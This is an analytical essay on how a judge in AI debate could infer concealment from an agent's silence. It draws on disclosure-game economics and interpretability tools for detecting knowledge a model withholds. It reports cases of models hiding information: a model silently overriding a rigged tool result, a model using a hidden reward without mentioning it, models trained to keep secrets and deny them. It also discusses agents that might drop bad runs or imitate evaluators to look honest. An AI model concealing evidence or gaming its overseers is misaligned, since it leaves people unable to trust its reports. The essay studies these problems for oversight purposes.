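Splitting the charge doesn't work for the remembered retraction, because no retraction notice would help the agent. The opponent could instead ask what the agent knows about the standing of the paper that described the method, which could be good or bad, but the judge can look up the paper's standing. The remaining dispute is whether the agent knew, and proof that its weights contain the information would show that without relying on its silence. Silence also can't show whether the agent could recall the notice when it wrote its report.

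### What a debater chooses to withhold

So far d has been a fixed number and every result has been either helpful or harmful. Real results vary in how helpful they are, and whether a mediocre one is worth disclosing depends on what the judge will assume if the agent says nothing. Economists have a standard model of this choice. Dye introduced it in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed it further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). In the model, a sender, such as a company manager, may have information that a receiver, such as an investor, would use to value the company. The sender can't lie about the information but can keep quiet, and a sender who has no information can't prove that.

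Suppose the value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and higher values are better for the sender. The sender is informed with probability p, which plays the role of q above. The receiver's estimate after silence is t. An informed sender gains by disclosing any value above t and by hiding any value below it.

The receiver therefore hears nothing from two groups. Uninformed senders make up a share 1 − p of all senders, and their values average 1/2. Informed senders with values below t make up a share pt, and their values average t/2. A receiver who understands all this sets t equal to the average across both groups:

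$$t=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2}+pt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p)+pt}$$

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)(1 − 2t) = pt². Now let s be the square root of 1 − p, so that 1 − p = s² and p = 1 − s². The equation becomes t² = s²(1 − t)². Taking square roots gives t = s(1 − t), and therefore

$$t=\frac{s}{1+s}$$

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) restates Jung and Kwon's condition for any distribution of values. The condition reduces to this formula when values are uniform and disclosure costs nothing.

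When half of all senders are informed, the informed ones disclose only values above 0.41. This threshold falls to 0.24 when 90% are informed and to 0.09 when 99% are. It reaches zero, meaning that informed senders disclose every value, only when the receiver is certain that the sender is informed.

Many silent senders have nothing to disclose. In the uniform case, their share of all silent senders is also s, which is 71% when p is 0.5, 32% when p is 0.9, and 10% when p is 0.99. The receiver's estimate is correct on average across all silent senders, but it is too low for the uninformed ones. When p is 0.99, the estimate is 0.09, although their values average 0.5. A judge would likewise underestimate an agent that never ran a second comparison, and the error would grow as the judge became surer that the agent had run one.

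A sender who withholds evidence below the threshold can also be exposed later. Jung and Kwon point out that investors sometimes learn bad news independently, and a manager then discloses information showing that things aren't as bad as they feared. The timing suggests that the manager had the information all along. With p at 0.9, an agent would hide a run worth 0.2, because the judge's estimate after silence is 0.24. If another laboratory then reports a poor result and the judge's estimate falls to 0.1, the agent gains by producing its run. If the run is dated, the judge could confirm that the agent had been withholding it.

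The model allows only one item, while a research agent may have run any number of experiments. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a hedge fund that trades privately before seeking outside investors. The investors don't know when the trading began, so the fund can drop the early weeks and present the rest as its full record. An agent could do the same by discarding three bad runs and numbering the fourth as run one. Jiang finds that funds sometimes include early losses anyway, because investors place some trust in a long record, which a fund that has traded only briefly can't produce.

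All of these models also treat the probability of being informed as given, although a sender may be able to influence it. In Escudé (2024), *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, the sender secretly chooses what to investigate. If the sender can prove some kinds of good news, the receiver learns everything the sender discovers, and the sender gains only by choosing not to learn certain things. An agent that suspects a second comparison would go badly can skip it and then truthfully say that it has no contrary result, and no test for possession would detect this.

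### How people and models read silence

King and Wallin (1991) ran the laboratory test closest to the problem of uncertain possession, reported in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*. Ueeda (2001) describes the design and results in *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?* In each of 50 trading periods, a seller offered an asset whose value was equally likely to be 15, 25, 35 and so on up to 85. Depending on the market, the seller had a 0%, 10% or 30% chance of not knowing the value, and buyers knew this chance. With these values, the Dye model implies that an informed seller should hide the lowest two when the chance of not knowing is 10% and the lowest three when it is 30%.

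In King and Wallin's experiment, sellers hid a wider range of values as the chance that a seller was uninformed rose, as the model predicts, but their thresholds didn't match the model's exact predictions. Sellers stayed silent in 8 of the 34 cases where the theory called for full disclosure.

Other experiments in which the seller is always informed have had mixed results. Ueeda reports that sellers disclosed about 96% of the time in one market with three possible values, but stayed silent about 42% of the time in another experiment with 201 possible values. In Ueeda's own 16 markets, however, sellers came close to full disclosure, and the number of possible values made little difference.

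Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, looked more closely at the receivers. They had 324 people play 45 rounds in pairs. A computer showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, the sender either reported it truthfully or skipped the report, and the receiver guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. Every receiver knew that the sender had seen the number, so in theory a skipped report should have led to a guess of 1.

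Senders reported over 90% of the 4s and 5s, but only 45% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. After silence, receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.3 on average, and those who learned the true number after each round guessed 1.9. When Jin and colleagues ran a version with ten numbers, the hidden numbers averaged 2.6, but receivers guessed 3.4 on average. By their estimates, most receivers were near one extreme or the other, either recognizing that silence suggested a low number or hardly suspecting it.

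These receivers were too trusting in a game where possession was certain, so their mistake isn't a reason to push human judges towards adverse inferences when possession is uncertain. The same habit would do little harm at q = 0.1, where silence is very weak evidence. The finding about feedback is more worrying for AI debate, because a judge will rarely learn what evidence a silent debater had.

Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, found that receivers also remained naive about silence when they could consult one another, and when the experiment gave them a realistic setting. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could reveal or conceal each of two attributes. Senders expected that revealing only one would make receivers more suspicious about the other, but receivers didn't become more sceptical.

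Debaters also have limited space, so they must leave out most of what they know. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) let senders show one or three signals from a pool that held either just that many, or ten, or fifty. Senders who could show their whole pool often concealed the bad signals, while those with larger pools showed their best signals and rarely left any space blank. Receivers were rightly more suspicious when the pool was larger, but they were still too optimistic.

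In the larger pools, then, silence was less of a danger than a full selection of flattering results. Silence about any particular item means little when the pool is large. An agent with 50 equally helpful results and room for three would mention a given one only 6% of the time, so even if it certainly held that result, the likelihood ratio would be just 1.06. A minority of senders in the experiment were also more honest than the theory predicts, refusing to show high signals when the true state was low. Farina and colleagues told receivers the size of the pool, whereas a debate judge would usually have to guess how many runs there were.

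Tests on language models address the problem less directly. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' price limits while the other knew only its own. One of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without lying and 1 meant misleading with technically true claims. Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3. On a matching scale of credulity, the uninformed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7, which is slightly trusting. When neither agent knew the other's limit, credulity scores fell to between 1.4 and 2.1.

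These ratings mostly measure how readily an agent accepted the other's claims, and they don't show what it would conclude from silence. Each agent also always knew its own price limit, so neither had to wonder whether the other had information to withhold.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models judge historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models read the evidence in three rounds and estimated the defendant's guilt after each. Without special instructions, the large models updated their estimates roughly as probability theory requires. But every model had all of the evidence by the last round, so none had to interpret missing evidence. Large models could also follow an updating rule given in the prompt, while small ones struggled. A developer could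 therefore probably get a large model to apply the formula 1/(1 − qd) when it judges a debate, but the model would still need a sensible value for q.

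## What it means for an AI system to possess evidence

The formula for silence requires the probability that the agent holds the missing item. The question is clear for a document, which the agent either has or doesn't have, but a model's knowledge comes in degrees. A model might correctly finish a sentence from a news story about a paper's retraction, yet fail to mention the retraction when asked whether the paper is reliable. A judge has to decide what counts as possessing the information before estimating the probability that such a model possesses it.

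### Five conditions

The charge that the agent remembers the retraction could mean any of the following:

- The information is *encoded*: the model's weights store it in some form.
- It is *retrievable*: some prompt that doesn't already contain it will make the model produce it.
- It is *active*: the model's internal activity represents it during the present exchange.
- It is *in use*: it affects the answer, so the agent would have written something different without it.
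- It is *reportable*: the model can state it in reply to a plain question.

Some of these conditions imply others. Reportable information is retrievable, since a plain question is a prompt, and retrievable information is encoded unless the model guessed it or worked it out. Information in use is also active. Otherwise, one condition can hold without another. For example, an agent may be able to report the retraction when asked even though that information was never active while the agent wrote its report, just as a chemist can forget to mention something they would remember at once if a colleague brought it up.

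The results of the unreported run, by contrast, would be in the agent's context window, which is the text it is currently working from, or in a store such as a folder of data files. They would not be in the weights, because training fixed those before the agent started work in the laboratory. This kind of possession most resembles having a document, because an exact text exists, someone else can copy it, and it stays the same however anyone phrases a question.

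The text in a context window is temporary. Agents that run for many hours often summarize or drop earlier text to make room. Unless an agent saved the file, it could read a contrary result early in a run and have no trace of it by the time it writes its report. The agent then no longer possesses the result, and the better complaint is that it failed to preserve it.

Stores raise the opposite problem, because an agent can have access to far more than it has read. An agent with permission to open 10,000 files possesses all of them, and one with a web browser arguably possesses every public retraction notice. Such broad access is weak evidence of concealment. Michigan's equal-access condition already addresses the public notices, and a request that names a particular file would address the 10,000 files by telling the agent where to look.

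### Why withholding needs both possession and control

For information learned in training, encoding corresponds to possession, reportability corresponds to control, and retrievability lies between them. If an examiner finds a prompt that makes the model describe the retraction in detail, that is good evidence of possession, but the model may still be unable to answer the question the judge asked.

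The law of possession has no close counterpart to active information or information in use. A company can possess a letter that nobody has opened, and a court can order the company to produce it. Whether information was active or in use bears on whether the agent left something out knowingly.

To withhold evidence, an agent must both possess it and have control over it. Suppose the agent's weights certainly contain the paper's standing, so that q = 1 in the ratio 1/(1 − qd), but the agent can't recall it. It would then be just as silent about a clean record as about a retraction. Its chance of disclosing a helpful item, d, would be zero and the ratio would be 1, so its silence would be no evidence of whether the paper had been retracted.

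Developers bear some responsibility for their agents' poor recall, since they choose how to train them. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and training can improve this. Poor recall is therefore a reason to penalize the developer or retrain the agent, but it doesn't make a retraction any more likely to exist.

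Control also depends on how hard the agent has to try. Arbitrators demanded that Venezuela search carefully for evidence. The equivalent for a model would be letting it reason about the question for at least as long as it could while writing its report.

### Facts that models store but fail to produce

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave the clearest early demonstration that storage and recall differ. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small language models on the biographies until the models could reproduce them almost perfectly, then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

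When each person had only one biography, a model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because these always came straight after the person's name. Enlarging the model and showing it each biography over a thousand times didn't solve the problem. But when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

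Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to find out why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could hardly ever identify the employer just after the person's name. It succeeded only after the model had read the earlier sentences and was about to reach the employer. The model had tied the employer to the preceding text instead of to the person, so it didn't retrieve the employer when a question gave only the name.

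A notice retracting an obscure chemistry paper may likewise appear in the training data only once or twice, in nearly the same words. But Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people improved answers about others who had only one biography. A model that has read many differently worded retraction notices might therefore recall a rare one better than the main result suggests.

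Much larger models trained on ordinary text still have a milder form of the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also usually answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

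GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first, and 11–12% with reasoning. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded. For popular pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

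Some facts seem to be even further out of reach. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. They then defined knowledge as a matter of ranking. If A is the set of correct answers to a question and W the set of plausible wrong ones, the model's knowledge under a scoring method S is

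$$K=\frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,w) \text{ with } S(a)>S(w)}{|A|\times|W|}$$

where a comes from A and w from W. A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. S can be external, using only the probabilities that the model gives to its outputs, or internal, using a probe.

The internal scores were higher for all three models, by an average of 40%, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% after also excluding questions where the model gave the correct answer in other words.

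One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave BMW a 76% probability and Volvo about 1%, and never produced the expected answer, "Volvo Buses". Yet the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all the BMW answers.

These models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning can greatly affect what a model recalls. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, giving them up to 100 attempts at each factual question. With reasoning on, the models produced answers they practically never reached without it, although most of the questions needed no working out.

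Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. With its reasoning replaced by "Let me think." repeated to the same length, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 26.2% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Most of the rest came from recalling related facts, which made the answer easier to reach. But some of these facts were false, and a model that invented facts while reasoning was more likely to answer incorrectly. An agent pressed to think harder about a retraction may therefore remember a real one or make one up.

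### How much of this knowledge is really hidden?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%.

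A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but the model's own preference for "yes" over "no" also ranked the valid one higher 89% of the time. The model favoured "yes" for every conclusion, but more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers, which requires no access to the model's internal activity, raised its accuracy to 81%. In a version with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage shrank from nearly eight percentage points to less than one.

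The small model's judgment of each conclusion was active but did not affect its answer. Villuri and colleagues call this miscalibration. They distinguish it from concealment, where a probe finds the answer but the output probabilities do not reveal it, and from absence, where neither the probe nor the probabilities reveal it. In a second task, the model had to track an ant's position over several moves. On longer paths, neither the probe nor the probabilities did much better than chance, which suggests that the probe wasn't simply indicating knowledge that the model lacked.

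This is strong evidence about judging logical arguments but weaker evidence about recalling facts. In *Inside-Out*, the probe beat the output probabilities on every model and type of question, but the size of the gap depended on how the researchers used those probabilities. Asking a model whether a proposed answer was true revealed more knowledge than measuring how likely it was to produce that answer, and this accounts for much of Llama's smaller gap. Some knowledge that looks hidden in a transcript is therefore available to anyone who can ask follow-up questions and see the probabilities.

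### The remembered retraction in three versions

Suppose the agent says it knows of no problem with the comparison method, but names the retraction when the opponent words the question differently. It clearly possesses the information. Whether it controlled the information when it first answered depends on how the two questions differ. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests for an effect of phrasing, and none was significant. The direction of the question did matter, since GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but only 74% when the question reversed that order.

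Poor recall is a doubtful excuse if a slight rewording reliably changes the agent's answer. It is a much more plausible excuse if the agent failed to say what was wrong with a method but could name the method when asked which ones had led to retractions. These patterns are averages across Wikipedia facts, so a judge should ask each question several times before giving the difference much weight. Once the agent has named the retraction, the information is in its context window, so any later denial in the same debate would be withholding.

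In another version, the agent fails to recall the retraction in 1,000 attempts, although a probe suggests the retraction is stored in its weights. If the agent sincerely tried and had time to reason, then, like the company whose machines can't read its own backup tape, it possesses the evidence but doesn't control it, so it isn't withholding it.

The opponent can make the task easier by reading out the notice and asking whether the agent recognizes it. In multiple-choice tests, the models that Calderon and colleagues studied did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, so they could recognize answers they struggled to produce. But the answer to a leading question is poor proof of what the agent knew beforehand, since the agent may agree only because the notice sounds plausible.

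The hardest case is an agent that uses information while denying that it has it. For example, it might say that it knows of no retraction, yet avoid the one calibration step that the retraction notice criticized. This could be a coincidence. Even if it isn't, the judge still needs to know whether the agent could have reported the retraction. If a copy of the agent readily describes the retraction in a conversation where it has no incentive to hide it, the agent probably possessed the information and could control whether to report it, so its denial was probably withholding.

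If no question gets the agent to retract its false denial, the agent may be using information that it can't report. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that the structure of a prompt could bias a model towards a wrong answer, which the model would then justify plausibly. The judge should trust such an agent's account of its own reasoning less, but has no grounds for treating the false denial as concealment.

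### When an internal state counts as a belief

The word "remembers" suggests that the agent believes the retraction happened, as well as having stored a record of it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model works like a belief.

The first condition is accuracy. A probe's readings of the model's beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. The second is coherence, which requires the readings to respect logic and survive rephrasing. If the model believes that the journal retracted the paper, for example, it should disbelieve that the journal did not retract it. The third is uniformity, which requires the same way of reading beliefs to work across subjects, such as chemistry and geography. The fourth is use, which requires the model to rely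 on the internal state that the probe reads when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the state and checking whether the output changes appropriately.

All four come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein show why accuracy isn't enough. In earlier work, they tested a probe that was over 80% accurate at telling true statements from false ones. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself. Similarly, a probe for the retraction could be detecting only that the agent associates a paper with criticism.

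Possession is a lower standard than belief. As with the application forms in *Efobi*, having the information doesn't show that anyone noticed it. An agent possesses information if it encodes it, but showing that the agent knowingly relied on a discredited method requires something closer to use. Uniformity, which Herrmann and Levinstein include partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find, matters less to a judge. An agent could believe that one paper was retracted even if no single probe could read all its beliefs.

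Many philosophers don't think that belief requires any particular internal state. Decision theorists work out what people believe from their choices, for example by having them choose between a dollar if one event happens and a dollar if another does. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter can work out a speaker's beliefs from what they say and do, provided the interpreter starts by assuming that most of those beliefs are true. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside language models because a model can't collect on a bet and, in 2024, did little besides produce text. An agent that plans and runs experiments for twelve hours provides much more behaviour to interpret, so their reason is now weaker.

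### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers met the same difficulty in trying to train models to report what they know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model may have inferred that someone has tampered with the camera, even though the footage looks normal. The problem is to find a training method that makes the model report such facts, whatever form its knowledge takes.

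Proving that a debater holds evidence requires some idea of what "the model knows" means, and in some cases there may be no fact that settles whether it knows something. The model might have no internal counterpart to the human concept in the question. For example, an agent might have learned that papers using a certain method tend to report implausibly good results, without representing that a journal had retracted one of them. It is not obvious whether this agent knows of the retraction.

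Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which announces a talk by Christiano, describes the talk's more modest aim as eliciting knowledge at least in cases where "there is little doubt about what the model knows". Retractions are fairly promising cases. "Retracted" is a human category with a public record, and if an agent can name the journal, the date and the reason, there is little doubt that it knows about the retraction.

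Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside mismatched concepts. This lets them define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, and a truthful answer as one that is true. If the agent's best guess is that no journal retracted the paper, its denial is honest even if untruthful. Proving that the paper was retracted can therefore show only that the denial was untruthful.

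### Is behaviour all a judge needs?

A sceptic could say that a judge doesn't need to look inside the model. Courts decide what people knew from what they said and did, without examining their brains. Calderon and colleagues used behaviour to measure even encoding, and suggest that the right prompt may draw out knowledge that seems visible only inside a model. Villuri and colleagues' results also support this view, if output probabilities count as behaviour.

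The sceptic's view fails if the judge sees only the debate, because concealment and ignorance can look the same there, as Dingeto (2026) also points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*. The debater's expressions of doubt may not help the judge distinguish them either. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examines a model trained on classical Chinese texts. Invented historical events were much less predictable to the model than real ones, which suggests that it had learned about the real ones. Yet it used more expressions of uncertainty on questions whose answers it had learned, because such expressions are often a matter of style in classical writing.

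The view is much stronger if someone can question the agent widely outside the debate. If the agent correctly gives the journal, date and reason for the retraction without having seen the notice in its prompt, no probe could add much to the proof of possession. If it does so in answer to a plain question, that proves control as well. A single detailed success is convincing, but even a thousand failures would leave open whether the agent lacks the information, can't recall it or is refusing to give it. A later success also doesn't show that the information about the retraction was active when the agent wrote its report.

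A theorem from Friedl and colleagues explains why an agent's good record on past questions can't rule out refusal. They imagine training an agent to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn either to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would think. Both policies get perfect scores in training and give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. According to the theorem, a training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well may produce the one that imitates the evaluator.

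A debater could similarly learn to admit to a retraction only when the judge would otherwise find out. It would look honest in every case the judge could check, but the judge can't check most of the cases where it might want to draw an adverse inference. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such agents, and it wouldn't apply to a training method that favoured honest ones. The sceptic is right that a judge who could observe all of the agents' behaviour could tell the two kinds apart, since they behave differently somewhere. But nobody can score an agent's answer to "Do you remember a retraction?" without some independent way of knowing what it remembers. Quirks of recall can't explain every false answer either. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and probes could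 usually still read the correct answer from their middle layers.

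## Finding withheld knowledge in a model's internals

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. At each token, its layers compute lists of numbers called activations, one layer after another, and the model uses the last layer's activations to predict the next token. Anyone with full access to the model can copy the activations from any layer. When an agent denies knowing of a retraction, its activations may still contain signs of the retraction, and researchers have built several tools for finding such signs.

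### How the tools work

The simplest tool is a probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an imaginary model with three neurons. A researcher prompts it about cats in various contexts and finds that the neurons' average activity is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and text that pushes the activations in that direction is probably about cats.

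A probe for retractions would need activations from passages about papers that the model knows a journal retracted, and from passages about papers in good standing. In one of the versions that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares, the direction w is the difference between the two averages:

$$w=\mu_{\text{retracted}}-\mu_{\text{sound}},\qquad \text{score}=w\cdot h$$

where h is the activation under test. A score above a chosen threshold counts as positive. Other probes find the direction by logistic regression, or ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it just lied, and read the activations that follow.

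A positive probe score is evidence that the information was active at that token. If the information appears nowhere in the text the model was reading, the weights must also encode it. But a probe only detects what someone trained it to detect, so the opponent must already suspect a retraction.

The logit lens requires no training and can be used without already suspecting what a model is withholding. A model's last step converts its final activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that step to activations from a middle layer. If "retracted" is among the most probable tokens at that layer while the model is writing "I know of no problem", the model was probably representing the idea of retraction. A list of single tokens can't show which paper the idea relates to, or whether the model represents that paper as retracted.

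A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Some features are active on almost everything, so Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked them by

$$\text{score}(f)=\bar a_f\cdot\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

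where ā is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and d is how often it is active in ordinary text. A feature active on one token in 10,000 gets four times the weight of one active on one token in ten. Like the logit lens, this can show that a concept was active, but only as reliably as someone has labelled the features. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature supposedly meaning "God" might activate on text with no logical connection to religion, and that different teams mapping the same model got different results.

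The newest tools translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and it adjusts the second to reconstruct better, so that together they minimize

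$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where R is the second copy. Untrained copies write nonsense, so the team first teaches them with summaries of the text that the model had read up to that token. After this stage the reconstructions account for about 30–40% of the variation in activations, and after full training for 60–80%.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Descriptions were right about broad themes more often than about details. A claim that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true.

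Tools that describe a model's internals are least reliable on details, which makes it harder to use them to prove possession. A description saying that the agent has doubts about a paper would deserve more trust than one naming the journal and year of a retraction, but the judge needs those details to draw the kind of precise inference that Lord Leggatt called for in *Efobi*.

All four methods read the model at particular moments, so a negative reading doesn't show that the weights lack the information. A positive reading can show that the information was active, which usually means the model possessed it, but not that the agent could have reported it.

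### A result that the model saw and left out

One of the case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues closely resembles the unreported run. The researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, but rigged the code tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

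Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. References to deception and a wrong answer appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that it had registered the discrepancy, rather than planned to deceive anyone.

They then checked the explanation with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result, but a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed it. The contrary result could therefore be read from the model's internals, even though it did not determine what the model wrote. A judge could fairly conclude that this model had the contrary result, but would need more evidence to conclude that the model left it out to mislead.

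Another experiment altered a piece of information to test whether the model was using it. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token's activations, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. This is good evidence that the model was using information about the reward. But the method is unreliable. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", worked about half the time.

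An investigator could try the same test on an agent that denies knowing a paper was retracted but avoids the calibration step that the retraction notice criticized. If the agent uses that step again after an edit that makes the paper seem sound, it was probably relying on what it had learned about the paper.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to infer what information Opus 4.6 held, but Cywiński and colleagues knew this about their models in advance because they had trained existing models to rely on a specific piece of information and to deny having it.

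The first kind of model had a secret word, such as "gold". It was trained on 300 conversations in which an assistant gave hints about the word, without using it, while a user tried to guess it. The second received an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like gibberish. It learned to follow the hidden instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, without revealing it. The third learned that its users were all women, or in another version all men, from 500 answers that fitted only one gender. In the version with women, for example, the answer to a question about daily iron intake gave the figure for women. When a user asked "What is my gender?", the model replied that it couldn't tell.

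The encoded instruction, like the results of the unreported run, was in the model's context window. The other two secrets, like the remembered retraction, were in its weights.

Before looking for the secrets, the researchers confirmed that the models used them. They gave each model a task that required its secret, such as choosing between two answers when only one was right for a woman. The trained models did about as well as untrained models given the secret in their prompt. Untrained models without the secret did little or no better than chance.

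A smaller model then acted as auditor. It was given the type of secret to look for, a single exchange with the secret-keeper and sometimes a reading of the secret-keeper's activations. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. The methods for reading activations included the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a method that lists the tokens whose numerical codes are most similar to the activation.

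The researchers also tried methods that need no access to activations. In one, they wrote the opening of the model's reply, "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, beginning with "Yes, it's:".

The table gives the auditor's success rate in percent for the word and the gender. For the instruction, it gives a score out of 100 for how closely the best guess matched it. "Best reading" means the internal method that worked best for each model.

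| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchange only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary exchange and best reading | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Ordinary exchange and best reading from the untuned model | 29.9 | 27.4 | 51.5 |
| Direct demand for the secret, and the reply | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Direct demand and best reading | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
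| Direct demand and a continued reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Direct demand and a continued user message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The third row is the control, for which the researchers took readings in the same way from the original model, before it had learned any secret. These readings gave the auditor almost no help and often misled it. They helped slightly with the encoded instruction because the original model could already decode some Base64. The useful signal must therefore have come from training, not just from giving the auditor extra words to think about.

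### Finding a secret and proving that there is one

The auditor knew that there was a secret and had to find its content, whereas proving possession requires first determining whether there is any content to find. In the control, the auditor still guessed a word, usually the wrong one. It could not answer that the model was hiding nothing, so an auditor following the same procedure would accuse an innocent research agent every time.

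Continued replies have a similar weakness, because the opening presupposes the answer. A model with no information about a retraction could still complete "The journal retracted the paper because" with a plausible reason. The control tested internal readings, so it doesn't show how such a model would continue the sentence.

A correct continuation is therefore stronger evidence that a model has the information when the answer is harder to guess. The question about gender has only two likely answers, so a model that lacks the information would be right about half the time, and a model that has it is only about twice as likely to give a correct continuation. A continuation that gives the right journal, date and reason for a retraction shows that the information is at least retrievable, because a model that lacks it would hardly ever guess all three.

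The timing of a reading also matters. For the secret word, readings doubled the auditor's success when the model was giving hints, but almost never helped when the model was refusing a direct demand. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without accessing the secret. An investigator who examines only the moment of denial may therefore find nothing, even if the agent is hiding something. Readings from when the agent was choosing its comparison method would be better, because knowledge of a retraction would have been relevant then.

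An opponent's question about a retraction can contaminate later readings of the model's internals, because any model that understands the question will represent the idea of retraction, whether or not it remembers one. A similar ambiguity appeared in the gender experiment, where the resemblance method sometimes turned up tokens for both genders.

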